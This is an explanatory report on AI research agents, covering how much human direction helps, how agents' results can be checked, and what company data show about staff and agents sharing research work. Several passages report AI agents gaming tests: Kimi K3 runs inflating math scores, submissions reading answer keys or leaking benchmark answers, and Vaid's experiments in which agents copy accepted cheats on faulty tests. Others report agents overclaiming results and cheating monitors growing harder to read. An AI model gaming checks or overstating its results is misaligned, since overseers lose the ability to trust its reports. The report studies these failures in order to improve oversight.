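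Doctoral students reviewed 15 papers from autonomous mode, and outside researchers reviewed the co-pilot papers.

| | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 |

Feedback seems to have made the papers sounder but no more important. Both scores are well below the 5.85 average for papers accepted at NeurIPS. The researchers who guided the agents rated the quality of their experiments 2.38 out of 5, while reviewers of autonomous papers by the same model had given 3.2. The researchers had found it hard to get the agents to do what they had in mind. Every co-pilot average for a single topic group is a multiple of a quarter point, which suggests that only about four people took part.

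The design doesn't separate the effect of human judgment from the effect of a second attempt. Every time a person sent work back, the agent got an extra try at that stage. In autonomous mode, it went on to the next stage and could return to earlier ones only after AI reviewers judged the report. A third group could have repeated each stage without notes, and a fourth could have received notes from an AI reviewer after each stage. Neither would have taken much time or money, since a full run with the model used in co-pilot mode took about an hour and cost $7.51.

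A later experiment helps a little with this problem. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics, ranging from none to a person approving each of the system's 23 stages. The best results came from intervening at a few important decisions, such as choosing the hypothesis, reviewing the experimental design and drafting the paper. If second attempts explained the benefit of feedback, approving every stage should have worked best, because it gives the most chances to send work back. However, people may have given less thought to each decision when they had to make 23.

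*PaperClaw* (2026) makes the related claim that human guidance helps mainly by improving an agent's worst runs, but its evidence is very limited. An autonomous paper and a guided one both scored 7.0, but they were on different topics. A third run stalled before producing any results and scored 3.0, and there is no report of guidance improving it.

### The paper accepted at ALIFE 2026

In October 2026, Sakana AI presented a successor to The AI Scientist that can work with people or alone. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that researchers wrote with a development version of the system. The team submitted only this paper, and ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject.

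The paper is about Error Diffusion, an old, biologically inspired method that trains a neural network without backpropagation. People chose the topic, the starting method and the benchmarks. They also set the rules for success, including one that banned the system from secretly using backpropagation. The system then extended the method from two categories to many and made training more stable, reaching 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. People then decided to try the method on reinforcement learning and prepared the test environments, and the system adapted the method to them.

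People also checked the code, results and references before submission. They removed citations that didn't support the text and added statistical analyses and missing citations, including the original source for Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. In one place the system had written that its method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, and people changed this to "performs on par with".

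These edits inserted words equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. After acceptance, the team answered the reviewers' comments with a larger revision, inserting 32.8% and deleting 15.6%. Word counts are a poor measure of what people contributed, though. Correcting the claim about the standard method took only a few words, but the original would have misled readers about a main result.

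The project can't show how much difference the people made, because nobody let the system finish the same study alone. The system did work alone on other questions, usually with a score to improve. In one case it received a published method for storing documents in a language model's weights, but the method confused facts from different parts of a long document. The system found that having the model select the part relevant to the question raised accuracy to 98.0%, while its other kinds of change had reached at most 51.7%.

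Lange and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. When the task was to train a model to solve math problems, two agents working in parallel matched a single agent's best score in less than half the time, but using four didn't reliably improve the final result. Letting agents share their notes sped up the search without significantly changing the final scores. These tests show the value of parallel attempts and shared information, but none of them varied the human contribution.

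The most informative result about human direction came from an oversight in the instructions for the mathematics task, which required agents to improve the training but didn't forbid changing the test. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent had the model answer each question several times and take the most common answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The automatic checks missed this, and people found it only in a later audit. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, followed the instructions so strictly that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress.

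### Which kinds of direction help

More human direction isn't always better. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that giving agents different vague starting points helped, while prescribing a workflow lowered performance. A person can direct an agent's goal, its starting point, its method, and when it stops or changes course, and the evidence that direction helps is different for each.

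Every study here gives the agent a goal, or at least a paper to start from, so none measures what happens without either. The Kimi K3 runs suggest that stating what must stay fixed is particularly useful. Such a rule takes one sentence to write and leaves the agent free to choose its approach. However, writing it requires foreseeing the loophole, which the people who wrote the instructions had not done.

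The evidence for suggesting starting points is better, since Wen and colleagues compared teams with and without them. Suggestions may help because agents left to themselves tend to pick the same obvious experiments, as they did in *rTaste*. But suggestions can also replace the agent's own ideas. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long project. After progress stalled, people told the agent to look for structural changes instead of tuning settings, and later gave it five example directions. The agent tried versions of all five, so those ideas were partly human even though people never chose a hypothesis or wrote any code.

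Rules about when to stop should help in principle, because agents often quit early or backtrack too little. Telling an agent to use its whole budget addresses only early quitting. To address backtracking, AutoResearchClaw requires the system to choose between repairing a failed experiment and returning to the hypothesis stage, but the choice still depends on the agent's judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests this judgment at points in recorded runs where the agent could take different directions and the later outcome shows which was better. It reports that models can learn to choose better and then complete more tasks. There is less evidence on what people should do. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) calls for controlled comparisons of human steering and stopping rules, partly because long runs produce so much material that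 people struggle to see where their guidance is needed.

Detailed instructions about method are the riskiest kind of direction, except in well-understood work such as post-training. An agent that follows them closely can do worse than one with more freedom, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it did not change its settings. A person who knows that a result will need a particular comparison or several random seeds can make that a condition of success and let the agent decide how to meet it.

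## Methods for checking an agent's results

Even when people direct an agent well, someone still has to check its results. Most people don't have time to read the full record of a long run, so they rely on quicker checks, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### A claimed gain of two points

Suppose an agent's paper claims that a new training method raises accuracy by 2.0 points over a baseline. The agent trained each method with five random seeds, and the scores within each method have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the difference between the two averages, is

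SE = √(1.0²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.63

The gain is 3.2 times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about 1.3% of the time. A reviewer who did this calculation would probably accept that the method works.

But the calculation accounts only for random variation between seeds. The agent may also have tuned its own method carefully and left the baseline at default settings. If tuning would have added 1.8 points to the baseline, the real advantage is 0.2 points.

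Leaked test data is just as hard to detect. If some of the test answers got into the new method's training data, all five of its scores may rise together, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Running 20 seeds per method would reduce the standard error to 0.32 but would not correct any inflation in the scores.

Or the agent may have left out some runs, for example by trying 20 versions of the method with five seeds each and reporting only the best. If all 20 are equally good, the best average will be about 0.8 points above their true level by chance. The real gain is then closer to 1.2 points, which ten runs can't clearly distinguish from zero.

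Rerunning the released code would give a gain of roughly 2.0 points in the first two cases. It would probably give a smaller gain in the third, but only with new seeds. The table gives a rough judgment of how fully each checking method lets a reader answer the four questions about trust.

| Method | Did the work happen as reported? | Is the number reproducible? | Does the conclusion follow? | Does the finding matter? |
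|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of the paper alone | No | No | Partly | Weak evidence |
| AI review with code and logs | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Weak evidence |
| Rerunning the code | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Records that tie numbers to files | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| A plan fixed before the results | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Independent replication | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

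### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 that tried several of these methods on a large scale. Agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. The company alphaXiv led the project with researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude, and most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

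The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. At about 2,000 numbers per study, there are far too many for a person to check by hand, but a program can look each one up. Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also publicly corrected their own work before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of posting a headline result. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, which removed one motive for exaggerating. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

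The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. In the two-point example, a gain of 1.0 point wouldn't be significant, but its confidence interval would run from −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the method might still be well worth using. Agents also once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger can't catch this kind of mistake, because the errors really are in the output files.

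### Reviewing with and without the code

In the last week of the experiment, one laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or under four cents each.

Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. The objection therefore gives an editor very little help in distinguishing a broken paper from a corrected one. The journal's editor, itself an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

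The project also tried 21 configurations of text-only AI judges, and all of them failed a simple sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer had a similar problem and would accept about half of the papers that people had rejected.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code for three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One submission's program verified answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another submission gave its model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a script in the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

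The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The original 91.7% could have passed a rerun and a check against the output files, because the code did produce that figure.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts to run on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had rated as major, 77 proved serious enough to reverse a study's main finding, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' comments were useful as a list of things to test, but a poor guide to which faults would overturn the conclusion.

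Maier doesn't report how often code-reading referees would raise false alarms. In the earlier test by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects even though it had the logs and code. Many agents in the community ran on the same model families and so shared blind spots, which limits how much a second AI review adds.

### Few new ideas

Removing wrong results through checking doesn't make the remaining ones important. Two Gemini models scored agent papers and 202 human preprints from the same months on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour and on matching claims to evidence, but 0.4 points lower on novelty and 0.3 lower on significance.

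These ratings call for caution because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured pipeline for replicating results. Ratings of papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from those of the human papers. The Gemini judges also read only the text, which the project's own tests suggest is an unreliable way to judge a paper.

A second comparison looked at what 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences contributed to continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without losing old ones. It found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a newly described phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Agents mostly diagnosed a problem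 in a test set-up they had built themselves, without solving it.

Conferences select for novelty and the agents' server didn't, so the comparison favours the human papers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Where agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still need human guidance. More communication among agents may not replace that guidance. Maier describes controlled trials in which agents that could see one another's scores explored less and clustered around whichever agent took an early lead.

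### Records that tie each number to a file

Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 runnable research agents in their survey came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Outsiders can therefore usually run the released code, but often can't tell whether it is what the agent ran.

YouRA, the system that Woo and colleagues built, creates such records as it works. It keeps the state of the research in a structured file instead of relying on the conversation history. A study goes through these steps:

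1. Six AI personas debate possible hypotheses. The system splits the winner into three to seven smaller hypotheses and writes them into the state file, each with conditions, called gates, that it must meet.
2. For each smaller hypothesis, an agent designs an experiment, writes the code and runs it.
3. A separate detector looks for mock data and hard-coded results. If it finds any, the agent has to repair the code before the result can go further.
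4. The system records whether the hypothesis passed its gates and adds a pointer to the evidence. If it still fails after repairs, the system redesigns the hypothesis or, if the results contradict it, returns to choosing the problem. The failed idea stays in the file so that later attempts don't repeat it.
5. Before writing, the system compares its predictions with the results. After writing, a reviewing step checks the draft against the state file and the documents from earlier stages.

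A separate model, GPT-5.2, reads short summaries of the records and decides when to continue, repair or go back. The agent that does the work therefore doesn't also decide whether the work is good enough.

Woo and colleagues tested YouRA on MLR-Bench's ten selected tasks, against MLR-Bench's own agent and The AI Scientist-v2. They ran all three systems on each of three Claude models. Four AI judges with access to the code, results and logs gave these average overall scores out of 10:

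| Model doing the research | MLR-Bench's agent | The AI Scientist-v2 | YouRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.42 | 3.88 | 5.05 |

YouRA led with every model, although none of the scores is high. The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, since YouRA had different tools and used GPT-5.2 as its controller. Woo and colleagues ran a better test of the stored record by replacing it with a short summary at each stage. The score fell by about one point on average, from 4.20 to 2.88 with Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.05 to 4.10 with Sonnet 4.6. Removing any of the other main parts also lowered the scores significantly, so the record isn't the only part that helped.

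The records seem to have kept invented data out of most papers. Two AI analysers agreed that 27 of YouRA's 30 papers relied on real data, compared with 17 for The AI Scientist-v2 and 11 for MLR-Bench's agent. But the records didn't clearly reduce the total number of false statements. AI judges flagged suspected faults, such as invented results, methods missing from the code and wrong citations. People then checked 270 of the flags and confirmed 75%. Scaling up from that sample gives an estimated 317 genuine flags for YouRA, 298 for The AI Scientist-v2 and 429 for MLR-Bench's agent. The difference between YouRA and The AI Scientist-v2 could easily be due to chance.

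A pointer can lead to a genuine result file while the text still misdescribes the method that produced it. Of the flags that people checked, they confirmed those about methodology at the highest rate, 92 out of 102.

VERITAS (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026), a system for testing hypotheses about medical images, saves the analysis plan, the outlines of organs or tumours, the statistical code and the output so that someone can rerun the analysis. It then labels the evidence using a fixed rule, so the record also covers the conclusion. A significant effect in the predicted direction counts as support. If there is no significant effect, VERITAS labels the hypothesis refuted only if the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. Otherwise, it labels the study underpowered. Such a rule would have prevented many of the 936-agent community's misreadings of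 null results.

With GPT-5.2 and a smaller OpenAI model, VERITAS reached the right verdict on 81.4% of the testable hypotheses, and 86.6% of its runs reported the four statistics needed to verify the result. However, the agents write the final verdict without seeing the label, and in this version they overclaimed at a rate of 20%, concluding "yes" where the label didn't say "supported". A program can easily find these mistakes in the record by comparing the verdict with the label, but the record doesn't prevent them.

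### Plans fixed before the results

A record of what an agent did may not show what it should have done. If a plan lists the versions, seeds and main measure before any results arrive, a checker can look for missing runs and for measures the agent chose afterwards. The checker has to use that original plan. In the "41/41" example, the agent counted its finished runs against a list that was missing some planned runs.

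*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) applied the idea to evaluating a whole system. After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system, registered four more runs in advance and reported all five. In each run, the agent chose its own research question and produced a finished paper without research input from people. Readers know they are seeing five papers from five runs, instead of the best few from an unknown number. This removes the selection problem that makes single conference acceptances hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the papers are good. External AI reviewers, which read only the papers, rated them at or near workshop level.

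A plan also can't fix a bad design. If the agent commits in advance to comparing its method with an untuned baseline, the comparison is still unfair. Research questions also often change as results come in, so an early plan may become outdated. It is more practical to let the agent explore freely and then require a fixed plan for the final experiments that will support the paper's claims.

Even a plan fixed in advance can be fairly flexible if it allows dated changes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on AI agents, each with a protocol that set the sample size, main outcome and analysis code before the experiment began. Any later amendment included a date and a reason.

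### Whether agents can police one another

Vaid's experiments are relevant to another form of checking that takes little effort, in which agents that share their work also watch for cheating. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating.

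When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in other OpenAI models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. That model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

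In one experiment, cheating spread between agents through a shared file even though an AI reviewer, which read the code, approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, almost always labelled "rejected", 59 (34%) also cheated, roughly five times the rate among agents working alone. Adding a note that an audit had overturned an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

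Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted", but they can still learn from rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes an experiment to see whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents were more effective when they came early. When nobody had labelled the cheat, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Starting again with a new agent also helped. On a second problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first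 agent's notes, 39% cheated.

In this set-up, an honest agent was certain to fail the visible test. In the community of 936 agents, by contrast, an honest negative result earned full credit, and one warning prompted another agent to withdraw its own paper. The difference in incentives may explain why the community's agents were better at correcting themselves, but the two projects also used different models and tasks. Either way, a team of agents needs some checks that its members can't see or influence.

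Reading the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works can also catch cheating, but this check is becoming less dependable, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute.

### What a machine-checked proof has that an experiment lacks

In mathematics, a reader can trust a result without trusting the agent. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this a central algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The theorem concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers much like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number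 of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines. The result of this check doesn't depend on how many earlier attempts failed, whether the agent tried to cheat, or how persuasively it wrote the paper.

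Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one the paper states, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out. A changed definition or an extra assumption could make the formal version easier to prove. A person has to compare the two statements and the definitions they use, which is far less work than checking 73,000 lines. This comparison becomes a bottleneck when many results arrive at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in one day in October came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

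An empirical claim has no equivalent certificate. Lean could check the arithmetic behind a standard error of 0.63 for a 2.0-point difference with five seeds per method, but not whether the agent tuned the baseline fairly, kept the test data separate or reported every run, because the numbers in the paper don't establish any of these. The fixed labels in VERITAS have the same limit, since they guarantee only the last step, from the statistics to the label.

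### Replication

The closest substitute is to repeat the experiment, and what this establishes depends on how much of the original is reused. Rerunning the same code with the same seeds tests whether the released files produce the reported number. Rerunning it with new seeds, as METR did for the speedrun gains, also tests whether the result was due to luck.

A replicator has to replace more of the original to find a leak or a weak baseline. Writing new code from the paper's description may reveal that the description is wrong or that the gain depended on a bug. Tuning the baseline independently can show whether the new method still beats it. Testing on new data can expose leaks, and it can also expose methods that work well only on some kinds of data, such as one that Anthropic's agents developed.

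An agent can do much of the checking, preferably one that runs on a different model. In Fujimura's system, a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. The rerun should catch missing files and numbers that don't match the code, and using a different model reduces the risk that both agents will miss the same errors. But a reviewer that starts from the original agent's records also uses its data and its choice of baseline, so it can easily repeat any errors in them.

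Replication from scratch by a person gives better evidence, and an expert who has rebuilt the method can also judge whether it is worth using. But replication may take weeks, while an agent can produce another paper in a day. The systems themselves also rarely include outside validation. In Ding and colleagues' survey, nine systems feed results back into their own next steps, but only one has external validation built into that loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

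## Company data on how staff and agents share research work

AI companies use agents heavily in their own work and hold records that outside researchers rarely see, such as what people typed and how much of the resulting code was used. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI's growing role inside the leading companies as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way. The companies' records cover everyday work, which staged tests can only imitate. But most published figures count code or rely on people's estimates, and each company decides which figures to publish.

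### Planning and execution in Claude Code

The largest dataset, from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers Claude Code users in general, not just Anthropic's staff. It includes about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions are about details such as which files to change and which commands to run.

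Suppose a user asks why a classifier's accuracy has dropped and tells Claude to compare the last two versions of the data. The user has made two planning decisions by choosing the question and the comparison. Claude makes execution decisions when it writes the comparison script and picks the commands. If Claude then decides that the one comparison answers the question, it has also made an important planning decision.

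On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. That number was about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

These percentages give every decision equal weight. Choosing the research question counts the same as choosing which of two similar checks to run first, so the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could be trivial or could include the most important ones.

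Most of the sessions also weren't research. About 56% involved writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents, and another 17% involved operating software. Only 13% produced analysis or documents, and the study has no separate category for research. It also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. The long unattended runs in earlier sections more closely resemble such use, so the 70% figure probably overstates how much planning people do across all uses of the tool.

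### What the user's expertise adds

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap seems to reflect differences in the work and the users. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions and 13% more output. That compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and 433% in the raw figures.

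Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. The strictest measure, verified success, requires both a model's judgment that the user achieved the goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved code change. The table gives rates adjusted for differences in the work.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
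| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

The ratings of user expertise and session success aren't independent, because models derived both from the same transcript. A user may look more expert because the session went well. The study is also observational, so it can't show that teaching novices the subject would raise their success rate.

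Readers can easily infer too much about research from the small gap between intermediate users and experts. Expert graders needed detailed knowledge of the subject to see the faults they found in agents' open-ended papers. A session with such a fault can still end with every test passing, and this study would count it as a verified success.

### Anthropic's account of its own staff

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published internal company figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

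Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity instead of quality. It is a particularly poor measure of research, where a two-line change to how a model learns can matter more than 10,000 lines of plotting code. An agent that writes long programs also raises the count even if no one learns anything from running them.

In a March 2026 staff survey, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI model. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Respondents had to imagine working without AI, which some may hardly remember. One employee, for example, had written no code for about five months. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers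 can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of employees' sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

"Open-ended" has a looser meaning here than in the shadow evaluations. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days a person would normally have needed. Nobody knew the cause at the start, but it was easy to tell when the problem was solved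 because the jobs stopped crashing. There is no such clear sign that someone has correctly answered a research question like whether a model's personality traits are separable.

Employees also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they learn which tasks it does well and give it more of them, the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. The rate understates improvement if employees give better models harder problems. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can change the rate in the short term, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of changes in Claude's ability.

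Another weakness is that the judge is a second copy of Claude, which may miss the same errors as the first. A lack of corrections isn't strong evidence either, because people correct only what they notice. In October 2026, Anthropic separately reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

### Choosing the next step

In one direct test of research decisions, Anthropic's researchers searched real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a person had followed a lead that sent the investigation off course for a while. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step.

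Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice in 51% of the 129 moments, and Mythos Preview did so in 64%. At this sample size, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's rate is about 56% to 72%.

The researchers chose these moments because the person had gone wrong, so even an average alternative had a good chance of looking better. As a check, they repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The real mix of the two kinds of moment is unknown, but if they were equally common and Mythos Preview also scored 20% on the second kind, the judge would prefer its suggestions 42% of the time overall.

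Hindsight also affects the comparison. The person's choice is judged with the knowledge that it led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. The rise is decent evidence that Claude is getting better at these choices, though it does little to show that Claude makes them better than Anthropic's researchers do.

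The gap between people and models is much clearer when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, but the comparison with a person working on the same program is fair.

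### What Anthropic's staff still do

Favaro and Clark conclude that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach has failed. They describe setting the direction as the only meaningful human role in the company's automated-researcher project. That description is too narrow, because people also built the scoring system and had to disqualify entries that involved cheating.

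Code review has also become a bottleneck, because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Human reviewers had let all of those bugs through.

One objection is that people still make the decisions that matter most, so automating everything else won't let AI drive progress. Favaro and Clark reply that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They also argue that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, people who spend most of their time setting directions can each steer far more work.

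The reply is persuasive for problems like the crashing training jobs, where the result shows whether a fix worked. It is less persuasive where agents misjudge their own results, because someone who steers ten projects then has ten sets of results to check. Favaro and Clark suggest that setting direction may be a single-digit percentage of the work, but they do not report how much time people spend on it or on checking results.

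### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

A December commentary by Huxiu gives the internal statistics as of September. AI wrote most of the code in 91.3% of code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add code to a shared codebase) were "fully autonomous", meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the agent repeatedly or rewrite important parts by hand.

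The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because a change that took two rounds of instruction counts as fully autonomous and one that took three doesn't, even if the third only asked for a clearer variable name. A Claude Code session with the typical four exchanges would also miss it. Anthropic's and Google's figures therefore seem to describe a similar way of working, in which AI writes most of the code and people keep intervening, although one company emphasises how much AI writes and the other how often people intervene.

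They also differ on speed, but a large gain in coding can have little effect on the whole. If a task takes up a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Huxiu and Anthropic both invoke Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the overall gain. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes it eight times faster. The whole project would be only about 1.36 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times faster, because people would still have to wait for months-long training runs and new data centres. The 30% is invented, but with any realistic share the overall gain is far below the gain in coding.

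Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI helping people to design, train and debug the next models, though it can also mean an AI system designing its own successor without people. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own and said that people would keep overseeing it.

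The October finding and the November statement can both be true. Acceleration means that progress is faster than before, but a factor can be major even if it only keeps progress from slowing. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Huxiu argues, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. The timing also differs, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, the last on 18 November.

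The emphasis did shift, though. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that Google credited Argon's better-than-expected score to more computing power and organisational investment. Argon is one of the models Kavukcuoglu discussed weeks later. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes with definitions and counts, while the coverage of the interview doesn't measure how much AI contributed. Four releases in five weeks don't measure it either, because a company can release several versions of the same model quickly without its research having sped up.

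### OpenAI's post-training claim

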